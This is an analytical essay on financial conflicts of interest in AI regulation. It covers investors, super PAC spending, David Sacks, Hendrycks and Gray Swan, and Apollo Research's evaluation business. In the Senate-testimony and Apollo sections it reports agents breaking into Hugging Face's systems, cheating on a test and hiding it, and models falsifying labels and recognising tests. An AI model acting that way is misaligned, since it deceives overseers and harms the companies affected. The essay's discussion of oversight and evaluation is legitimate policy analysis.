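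*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. The paper opposes a central AI regulator, and playing up this danger would have strengthened its case, so the concession is more persuasive. But it also warns that many other groups, including lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, would try to influence such a regulator.

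Neither reply says much about companies that sell audits. The Illinois law exempts small AI developers, which answers part of Metcalf's concern, but Connecticut's cap of five IVOs could still shut out small auditors. An auditor that expected to be one of the five would have good reason to defend the limit, probably on grounds of quality and safety.

Yew and Judge raise the opposite concern, that companies use safety work to avoid regulation. They build on legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that people can design software to reduce the burden the law places on them. They suggest that a company might avoid existing rules, for instance, by encrypting personal data and then arguing that privacy law no longer covers it. They add that companies can also use safety techniques to influence future rules, by persuading lawmakers that voluntary measures are enough.

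Yew and Judge's main example is the claim that the science of AI evaluation is still young. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it in 2024 as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early" on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. Yet both companies use evaluations to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards under their voluntary policies. Yew and Judge think the companies treat the science as strong enough for self-regulation but too weak for law. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* makes a related complaint that the government let industry expertise lead its approach to AI, and large parts of the industry then fought SB 1047's fairly narrow requirements.

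The companies' strongest reply is that evaluations are immature. CDT reached a similar conclusion in its 2026 review of proposals for outside assessment, and a law that fixed today's tests in place could require developers to pass bad tests for years. A company can also use an unreliable test as one warning sign among several and still reasonably object to fines based on it. Yew and Judge themselves say that safety techniques may provide real protection even when they also help a company avoid regulation.

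Immature tests are a good reason to keep specific tests out of the law, but a much weaker reason to reject every requirement. An Illinois auditor, for instance, doesn't need a perfect test to check whether a developer followed its own safety plan. If a company says the science is too young, lawmakers can ask which duties it would accept now.

An auditor has the opposite temptation, to overstate how reliable its tests are, because lawmakers are unlikely to require a service that doesn't work. Error rates would help lawmakers judge both claims. If an auditor plants 20 faults in a model and its test finds 12, lawmakers learn more from that result than from either company's opinion of the science. They would also need to know how often the test reports a fault in a model that has none.

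## Comparing the interests of investors who oppose regulation

A bill's opponents may have far more at stake than an investor who supports it. In the earlier worked example, an auditor's investor could gain $4 million from the audit law, and a lawmaker who learns this may discount the investor's advice. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. If a rule lowered the value of either company by 1%, its shareholders would lose about $10 billion, or about 250 times the $40 million that the audit law added to the auditing company's value.

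Four measures help compare the two sides: the size of each holding, how much its value depends on the rule, how much the holder spends on politics, and how accurate the holder's claims are.

### The case for light regulation and the people who fund it

Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest American venture firms, owns shares in OpenAI and hundreds of start-ups. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports from election filings that the firm's co-founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, and *AI Industry Picks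 up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported at the time that it aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter rules.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the network's biggest donors. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's own staff objected. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the network received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026 and that, according to an associate, the investor Ron Conway regretted giving to it.

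Donations of this size can make financial sense for a large shareholder in an AI developer. Suppose a donor owns 1% of a company worth $1 trillion, and a proposed rule would reduce the company's value by 1%. The donor would lose $100 million, so a $25 million donation would pay for itself if it cut the rule's chance of passing by 25 percentage points. The auditor's investor could not recover a $25 million donation, because the audit law could earn them at most $4 million.

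The calculation shows what a donor could afford but doesn't explain why anyone gave. Andreessen's public argument is about small companies. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) quotes a November 2025 post in which he wrote, "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer." A venture firm with hundreds of start-ups has a financial reason to say this, and it also hears from their founders about what compliance costs them.

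### David Sacks in the White House

David Sacks, who founded the venture firm Craft Ventures, became President Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and kept many investments in both fields. Federal criminal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. The person who appoints an official can waive this restriction after deciding that the official's financial interest isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work.

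Sacks received two waivers. The first, in March 2025, covered "particular matters of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. This let him work on rules for the whole industry. *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* reports that the second, in mid-2025, covered AI holdings.

Weiss reports in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (2025) that Sacks and Craft disposed of more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own. Sacks also sold shares in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But in December 2025 he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

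That number is a limited measure of financial interest, because 400 small stakes in software companies could be worth less than one stake in a leading developer. Outsiders had trouble finding out what the stakes were worth. According to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, nobody could check the facts behind the crypto waiver because Sacks's financial disclosure form wasn't public.

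Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that let Sacks profit from public office. Sacks replied that selling the shares had cost a lot of money, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers and found no conflict in the venture firm's investments. The sales are evidence in Sacks's favour, but Sacks still has an interest in the holdings that weren't sold. Official approval makes it lawful to work despite a conflict, but doesn't remove the conflict.

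Sacks also had unusually direct influence, since a White House adviser who keeps raising the same proposal is far more likely to change the outcome than a witness at a hearing. He helped shape the order Trump signed in December 2025, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws considered too burdensome. Sacks had pressed the idea several times before it succeeded, and Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Google had lobbied for it for months.

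Sacks left the post in March 2026 and became co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Reuters. Andreessen also sits on the council. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that the White House job was limited to 130 days, which Sacks did not serve consecutively. Senator Warren's office (2025) had already asked whether Sacks had exceeded the limit.

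Sacks's new role is advisory, but he remains prominent. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI, and quoted him saying that fears about the technology were "becoming a panic". In *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, Hashim (2026) found in a Utah company filing that two senior Craft executives are directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Craft said it was neither a donor to the group nor involved in it, and that employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

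Innovation Council Action promised to spend $100 million on the 2026 midterm elections. It set up a political committee, then dissolved it without raising or spending anything. A list of political money based on launch announcements would have included the full $100 million.

### Election money on both sides

The largest published total comes from Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter campaign finance rules. It calculated in September 2026 that AI developers, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and to nonprofits that don't disclose their donors. The total includes donations from both OpenAI's leaders and Anthropic, so it doesn't measure only spending against regulation.

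Anthropic gives mainly to Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not use the money for elections. One such donation, in July 2026, was for $20 million. These donations can still help campaigns indirectly, because money for policy advertising can free other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports regulation, according to a July 2026 report, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

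Other donors also funded the campaign for safety rules. In October 2026, Curi reported in Axios that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in both parties. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab. Another donor was Guardrails Alliance, which has support from technology workers and had raised $11.7 million.

After the election, Stan put spending by AI super PACs in both camps at $79 million across 68 congressional seats, a figure from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) puts the combined total for crypto and AI at $250 million, about $170 million of it from crypto.

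| Amount | What it counts | Whose money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million | Donations before the midterms | Developers, executives and investors in both camps | Campaign Legal Center |
| $48 million | Political spending and donations by mid-October | Safety groups and individual donors | Curi |
| $28.4 million | Super PAC spending by mid-October | Leading the Future and its affiliates | Hashim and Irwin |
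| $79 million | Super PAC spending on congressional races, as counted after the vote | Both camps | Stan |

By mid-October, supporters of safety rules appear to have spent more than Leading the Future, at $48 million against $28.4 million. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first includes money from individuals and the second covers only one network. Supporters also spent more in the single biggest contest, the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million there against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million for the race, which was 42% of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

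The $48 million in spending by supporters of regulation is more than the auditing company's entire increase in value in the worked example, so investors' stakes in AI auditors can't explain it. Donors with large holdings in Anthropic could afford it, but their shares would probably lose value if strict rules slowed the company down.

Election filings don't always show where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A campaign finance watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to questions about it.

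A group's spending is also a poor guide to its influence. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and lost the competitive race it spent the most on, for a Senate seat in South Carolina. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) likewise found that such groups struggled to turn money into victories. White describes how the crypto industry's main super PAC got a high win rate by backing favourites. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

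Unspent money can still affect politicians who fear becoming its target. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, donated to candidates open to taking AI risks seriously. Eliosoff told Curi the donations were meant to keep "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" from frightening candidates into silence, as Eliosoff thought crypto money had done in 2024.

### Disputed claims

The most notorious claim about California's SB 1047 was that it could send start-up founders to prison. Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Ralston once ran, warned in June 2024 that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill at the time required developers to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury. But perjury means deliberately stating something false, so a founder who made an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have committed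 it.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, listed the prison claim among several misrepresentations of the bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, also rejected the claim, and removed the perjury provision in August 2024. After that, the bill contained no criminal penalties, so anyone who repeated the claim was wrong about the bill's text as well as perjury law.

Some of the opponents' other complaints had more substance. Early drafts of the bill were unclear about whether a developer who released a model publicly would have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers. Such a requirement would have been impossible to meet and would have discouraged anyone from releasing such models. Wiener amended the bill to limit the duty to copies the developer controlled. Investors with a stake in open models had good reason to notice this problem, and lawmakers would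 have missed a useful correction if they had ignored them.

Supporters of regulation also make claims that suit them, such as Juniper's market forecast. Public First called the midterm results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Leading the Future did badly, but most Republicans backed by either network lost, and Public First failed to elect Bores despite spending $15 million. Voters may have been reacting to data centres or the Republican Party at least as much as to AI safety rules.

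Much of the advertising made no checkable argument about AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement, while another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

### Whether regulation protects large companies

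The best argument against AI safety rules is that large companies can afford them and small rivals can't. Compliance has fixed costs, so a $2 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $10 million. If the start-up gave up, its larger competitor would gain more from the rule than it paid for the audit.

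Harrison (2025), a partner at the venture firm Contrary, uses a version of this argument in *Who Does AI Safety Regulation Protect?* to explain why large developers talk about safety. Harrison quotes Vice President JD Vance's advice to ask whether a rule requested by "a massive incumbent" benefits the public or the company, and traces the positions of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta to their investments. Harrison doesn't apply the same test to Contrary, which makes money when start-ups succeed against established companies.

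Supporters of regulation reply that lawmakers can exempt small firms. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and expensive modifications of those models. The Illinois audit law exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less. The start-up in the example would pay nothing under either measure, which is a strong argument against the claim that such laws would crush ordinary start-ups.

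The argument that size thresholds protect smaller companies is weaker for companies that expect to grow. A developer with $450 million in revenue might delay an expansion that would bring it under the Illinois law, while its larger rivals already have compliance departments. Lawmakers can also lower a threshold later, as California's ASSURE Act would do for computing power. A start-up that builds on another company's model may also face higher prices or later releases if the developer passes on its costs.

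States had passed more than 100 AI laws by December 2025, mostly about deepfakes or disclosure rather than frontier models. A size threshold in a frontier safety law doesn't help a small company that has to follow different disclosure rules in twenty states. Andreessen's complaint about a patchwork is much more convincing for these laws than for the Illinois audit requirement.

Harrison's explanation doesn't fit the behaviour of the largest companies very well. If Google and OpenAI expected state safety laws to protect them from competition, they probably wouldn't have spent months lobbying for an order against those laws. They may have preferred a single federal law that they could help write. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the super PACs backed by OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz as trying to block state rules and punish the lawmakers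 who propose them.

In the autumn of 2026, however, some AI companies asked the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sacks opposed this and warned of "regulatory capture". An agreement that froze the leading companies in their current positions could protect them far better than an audit law, so the warning deserves an answer even though Sacks has investments in possible competitors. Whether the agreement protected them would depend on its terms, especially whether a newcomer could catch up while the leaders waited.

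### Why holdings are a poor guide to positions

Many investors own shares in both AI developers and auditors, which might give them reasons both to oppose regulation and to support it. Andreessen Horowitz co-led a $100 million round in 2025 for LMArena, which ranks models. Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI shareholder, co-led an $80 million investment in Irregular, which tests leading models for security risks. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* reports that venture capitalists at San Francisco's Tech Week in October 2026 welcomed the White House's hands-off approach, as might be expected of investors in AI developers.

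Such a firm may have to guess whether a law would make or lose it money. Suppose a venture firm owns 10% of the auditor in the worked example and 0.5% of a developer worth $1 trillion. An audit law would bring it $4 million through the auditor. If the law reduced the developer's value by 0.1%, the firm would lose $5 million on that stake, for a net loss of $1 million. If the reduction were 0.05%, it would lose $2.5 million, for a net gain of $1.5 million. Nobody can forecast a law's effect on a developer's value precisely enough to distinguish these two cases.

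Anthropic's behavior contradicts the theory more plainly. Safety rules would bind the company and could delay its products, yet it supports them and pays for the campaign. Sincere concern about AI would explain this, as would a belief that strict rules would hurt OpenAI more or that a reputation for safety attracts customers and staff. Support for a rule that burdened Anthropic more than its rivals would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

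OpenAI shows that people who share a financial interest can still disagree about regulation. Its president gave millions to Leading the Future, while some of its researchers donated to the other side and staff helped to stop the president's second gift. The company endorsed California's two auditing laws. Leading the Future was also inconsistent, spending $200,000 to support Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

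Investors' holdings are more useful for predicting which details of a law they will fight over than for predicting their overall position. An investor in both auditors and developers might accept yearly audits but resist any power to delay a release. Holdings predict an overall position best for a fund such as Juniper, whose investments would nearly all gain from the same law.

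## Two cases assessed: Gray Swan in 2024 and Apollo Research in 2026

In 2024, Dan Hendrycks promoted a California AI safety bill while he owned part of Gray Swan, a start-up that sold tools for testing AI models. In September 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations of AI models to a Senate subcommittee. Apollo sells such evaluations. Hendrycks dealt with the conflict of interest by giving up his shares. Apollo kept its investors and reserved board seats for people who are supposed to put its mission first.

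### How Gray Swan became an issue

Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that considers AI a possible cause of human extinction. After State Senator Scott Wiener contacted the centre about regulation, it set up a lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, partly because charities can do only limited lobbying. The fund then co-sponsored Wiener's bill, SB 1047, with two other groups. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, these were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that wanted a state computing cluster for academics and others.

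Accounts differ on how much of the bill the fund wrote. The online magazine Pirate Wires reported that the fund wrote it "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, had said on a podcast that the fund gave technical advice while Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. Goldman (2024) reports in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks played a big role in the drafting. On any of these accounts, Hendrycks had enough influence for a private interest to matter.

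One copy of the Pirate Wires article, Gorrell (2024), *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill*, is dated 19 June 2024. That can't be right, because the article describes testimony Hendrycks gave on 2 July. It also refers readers to the magazine's background piece on the bill, which seems to be one from 17 July. June is probably a typo for July, in which case the article appeared on Friday 19 July and Gray Swan's launch "on Tuesday" was on 16 July.

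| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Wiener publishes an outline of an AI bill and seeks outside help with it |
| February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 2 July 2024 | Hendrycks testifies for the bill |
| Probably 16 July 2024 | Gray Swan launches publicly, with Hendrycks as a co-founder |
| Probably 17 July 2024 | Hendrycks writes online that Gray Swan doesn't plan to sell the audits in the bill |
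| Probably 19 July 2024 | Pirate Wires publishes its article |
| 25 July 2024 | Gray Swan announces that Hendrycks will give up his shares |
| August 2024 | The legislature passes the bill, by 49 to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate |
| 29 September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes it |
| 28 May 2026 | Gray Swan's $40 million funding round becomes public |

When Hendrycks testified, Gray Swan was still operating in secret. A legislator who looked into his interests that day would have found the nonprofit but probably not the company. Hendrycks may have told Wiener or the committee about the company privately, but neither Pirate Wires nor Gray Swan addresses this. If he didn't, that was the most serious failing in the case.

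### What SB 1047 would have been worth to Gray Swan

SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test whether a model could help cause a disaster such as a mass-casualty attack, and be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

The audit rules changed as the bill moved through the legislature. The version Wiener introduced relied on developers to certify their own compliance to a new state agency. By the time of the July dispute, amendments had added a yearly audit by an outside firm. The final text kept the audit, starting in 2026, and assigned an existing agency to write the audit rules. Auditors would have assessed whether the developer had complied with the bill and whether its internal controls worked, much as auditors in Illinois will from 2028.

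Pirate Wires alleged that Hendrycks could profit from a market he had helped lawmakers create, and that Gray Swan could gain power over the whole industry by setting its safety standards. Hendrycks replied that the bill called for the sort of audit an accounting firm like PwC does, which checks whether a company did what it said it did. His description fits the bill's final text. Pirate Wires answered that an accounting firm would still need test results, which a Gray Swan product called Shade could supply.

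That answer is the article's best point, because SB 1047 would have given developers good reason to buy more testing, no matter who signed the audit. The claim about power over the industry is much weaker. Pirate Wires first reported that the new state agency could choose the auditors, then later corrected this. The article still warned that Hendrycks could control how the standards were enforced, although the bill gave neither him nor Gray Swan any role in enforcement.

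As a rough estimate, if the bill had led ten developers to spend an extra $1 million a year each on outside testing, and Gray Swan had won a quarter of that, its annual sales would have risen by $2.5 million. At a valuation of eight times revenue, this would have added $20 million to the company's value and $4 million to the stake of a founder with 20% of the shares. An ordinary witness would be responsible for only a small part of such a gain, but Hendrycks helped to draft the bill, so it may be fair to attribute most of it to him.

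The case for SB 1047 rested on the danger that a very capable model could help someone cause mass casualties, not on Gray Swan. The Center for AI Safety had published its warning about extinction in May 2023, more than a year before Gray Swan launched. Support for the bill also extended beyond Hendrycks's circle. Astral Codex Ten reports that both sides worked together on a neutrally worded poll, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%. The poll can't show that the bill would have worked, but it makes it harder to describe the bill as a way to advance one founder's business.

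OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk's company xAI supported it, and Hendrycks advised xAI on safety for $1 a year. Newsom said he vetoed the bill because a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

### What the divestment shows

Gray Swan (2024) responded that it held no position on SB 1047 and that its business model did not depend on the bill. It also wrote, "We are not and will not be an AI compliance auditing company", whereas Hendrycks had written only that the company did not intend or plan to do such audits. Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser.

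He seems to have done so. In November 2024, when he also became an adviser to the data company Scale AI for $12 a year, he told Goldman, "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity." Gray Swan was one of those other roles. Astral Codex Ten writes that he gave the shares away, but neither Gray Swan nor Goldman says who received them.

Astral Codex Ten puts the value of the shares at about $20 million. The blog drew much of its account from anonymous supporters of the bill, and Gray Swan's statement gives neither the size of the stake nor a price. At $20 million, the shares would imply a company worth $100 million if Hendrycks owned 20% of it, or $200 million if he owned 10%. Those are high valuations for a company that had just launched. By comparison, Goodfire raised $7 million that August, which would value it at about $35 million if its investors received a fifth of the company,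 a fairly typical share.

The figure looks more plausible as an estimate of what the shares would be worth today. If Gray Swan's investors paid $40 million for a fifth of the company in 2026, the company was worth $200 million and a 10% stake was worth $20 million. Even so, Hendrycks probably gave up more in 2024 than SB 1047 could have earned him. At Goodfire's valuation, a 20% stake was worth $7 million, compared with the $4 million gain in the rough calculation.

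The divestment meant that Hendrycks could no longer profit from SB 1047 through Gray Swan. He decided to divest two months before Newsom decided on the bill. This is some evidence of sincerity, since someone who mainly wanted money could have kept the shares and stopped campaigning, but Hendrycks gave up the shares and kept campaigning. However, he acted under public pressure, and he had already helped draft the bill, so the divestment can't show what influenced the drafting. He also kept a working relationship with the company and may well have wanted his co-founders to succeed.

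Published accounts of Gray Swan's later business support its claim that the business didn't depend on SB 1047. By 2026 its customers included leading AI developers that the bill would have covered, and it had raised $40 million without the bill becoming law. Other regulation may still help the company, and the Illinois law will test the promise, because developers there will soon be looking for auditors.

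Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest until at least late July 2024, and Astral Codex Ten is wrong to treat it as something trolls made up. He promoted the bill while he owned part of a company whose tools could have helped developers comply with it. The allegation that he shaped the bill for profit is unproven, and the audit provisions count against it because they suited accountants better than Gray Swan. His percentage of the company and what he told lawmakers before the launch are still unknown. A charge of regulatory capture fails because the bill never became law.

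### Apollo's investors and its mission seats

Apollo Research started in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that handles money and legal duties for another group. When Apollo became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, it said a nonprofit would struggle to meet the demand for its work. It expected frontier AI safety to become a large market and added, "We actively intend to build out and shape this market." A company can shape a market through policy as well as through better products, so this statement is a fair reason to look closely at Apollo's advocacy.

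The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, its first sale of shares to investors. Juniper, the Safe AI Fund, Macroscopic Ventures and several others also invested. The announcement doesn't give the amount raised or the size of anyone's ownership stake, including Hobbhahn's.

A change of this kind could let private owners take over research that donors had paid for. Apollo reports that an outside firm valued the intellectual property the new company wanted, and that the company bought it at that price, which Apollo didn't publish. Apollo had also been telling its philanthropic funders since 2023 that it might become a company. Donors still pay for part of its research and governance work.

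To protect its mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board as "mission seats". Their holders must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The board had only three seats in January, so it had one mission director, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit.

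The mission seats make up a third of the board, whether it has three members or six. Mission directors can see what the company is doing, argue against it and vote. The other directors can outvote them unless the mission directors have a veto, and Apollo hasn't described one. The announcement also leaves out who appoints the mission directors and can remove them.

Even a strong mission director might do little about a conflict of interest in policy. Apollo's mission is to reduce extreme risks from AI, and a law requiring more evaluations could serve both that mission and the investors. Kokotajlo would have good reason to support such a law. The seats are meant for cases where the mission and profit conflict, for example if a large customer wanted Apollo to soften a report.

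### What Apollo could gain from a rule

Apollo's main product, Watcher, monitors AI coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes one part that blocks or redirects an agent in real time and another that lets security teams examine what their agents have done. Any business that uses coding agents could buy Watcher, so its possible market is much larger than the handful of companies that build frontier models.

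In the same update, Apollo announced that it would open a Washington office in June 2026 to develop policy on scheming and other risks, with a focus on government procurement and national security. Apollo uses "scheming" to mean a model knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. Procurement matters commercially because a federal requirement to monitor AI agents could create customers for Watcher, even without an audit mandate.

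A rule requiring developers to host embedded evaluators would probably bring in less. If five developers each had to host a team of six all year, and Apollo won a third of the work at $500,000 per evaluator, it would earn $5 million a year. At a cautious valuation of twice annual revenue, Apollo's value would rise by $10 million, and a fund with a 5% stake would gain $500,000.

Apollo might gain more from embedded work through its reputation than through evaluation fees. A bank choosing a monitoring product could reasonably prefer a company whose evaluators work inside OpenAI. Evaluators would also learn how the most advanced agents misbehave, which should help them build better monitors. An estimate of evaluation fees would leave out both benefits.

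### The Senate testimony

Hobbhahn testified on 30 September 2026 at a hearing about rogue AI agents. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Chris Painter, president of the nonprofit evaluator METR, testified that about 700 agents took part (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it.

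Hobbhahn recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development and stronger monitoring, both of which Apollo sells. He also recommended keeping models' reasoning open to human inspection. Although Apollo sells monitoring, he acknowledged to the senators that researchers have no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning people can't understand.

The public record of the hearing shows Hobbhahn's employer but not the nature of its business. The witness list in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Rogue AI* (2026) lists him as chief executive officer of Apollo Research, and Liu calls him its chief executive and co-founder. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) introduces Apollo as an organisation that studies scheming. A senator who relied on these descriptions could easily have taken Apollo for a nonprofit like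 METR. The descriptions don't establish that Hobbhahn hid anything, because a fuller disclosure would belong in his written testimony, which the committee published with the witness list.

Kokotajlo testified at the same hearing. In his opening statement, he named the AI Futures Project and his former employer, OpenAI, but not the seat on Apollo's board that he took in January (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). If he still held the seat, senators could not have known from his statement that he helped oversee the company of a fellow witness who also warned about deceptive AI.

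However, Kokotajlo's proposals were hardly designed to promote Apollo. He asked for much more transparency from AI companies and a sharp cut in the computing power they use to automate AI research. That cut would slow the development of the models Apollo evaluates.

### Whether Apollo's argument depends on its investors

Apollo published four posts about the hearing and embedded evaluators between 29 September and 1 October. The first, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argues that outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release, when it may already have caused harm inside the company. The Hugging Face incident, for example, began much earlier in development. Evaluators who test late also learn little about the company's own monitoring and procedures, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

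Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns this into four claims that a developer should be able to support: that training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would have noticed any reasoning that led to it. An outsider with access only to the finished model can check part of the second claim, but would need training records and internal logs to check much of the rest.

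Apollo Research wanted more evaluation long before it had investors. In October 2023, Apollo wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit* that evaluations were "a vital lever" for reducing the risks from the most capable AI. In April 2024, it argued that rigorous evaluations should examine a model's internals as well as its answers. It made nearly the same recommendation in May 2026, four months after announcing the investment.

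By September 2026, Apollo was asking for access equal to an employee's. The request had grown after Apollo took on investors, but by then AI agents had also hacked a real company, and the leaders of several frontier developers had publicly promised to let evaluators in, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) notes.

Apollo also had a commercial interest before 2026. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it said it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market value. A nonprofit that sells evaluations benefits when governments and developers want more of them, so although the early posts show that investors didn't create Apollo's position, they can't show what Apollo would have argued without that income.

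People with no shares in Apollo make the same argument, and some made it before Apollo did. Eleven days before Apollo's post, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked all frontier developers to embed evaluators. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, and a larger market for evaluations would bring them no obvious income. Other signatories have more at stake, including a co-founder of AIUC and the chief executive of Fathom. Kokotajlo also signed.

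Two organisations that don't sell evaluations support Apollo's main complaint, which is about last-minute testing. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* argues that outside evaluators, including Apollo, lack the time and access to test models rigorously. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, favours testing at intervals throughout a system's life. Neither position amounts to a demand for embedded evaluators.

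Apollo has also published a result that made its own service look less useful. It tested OpenAI's Astra model over three days and found that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier model. But Astra showed signs of recognising the test in 41% to 51% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. An evaluator that only wanted to please customers would have emphasised the 0.17%. However, the conclusion supports Apollo's request for longer and deeper access, so it is better evidence that Apollo was honest with a client than that it is indifferent to the policy.

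Apollo Research argues that developers know their own training runs best, but an outside firm can build expertise on scheming and spread the cost across several developers. Apollo is open that this works only if outside assessments become normal practice rather than a one-off favour from one company. The reasoning is sound, and it also means that this part of Apollo's business makes sense only if the market for assessments is large enough.

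### The pilot at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Apollo announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and examine the four claims. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the other main terms. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo independently establishes it, though Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

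OpenAI also chose METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* reports that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. Taking no payment didn't get Transluce much better access. Its pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI must approve the staff it sends, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

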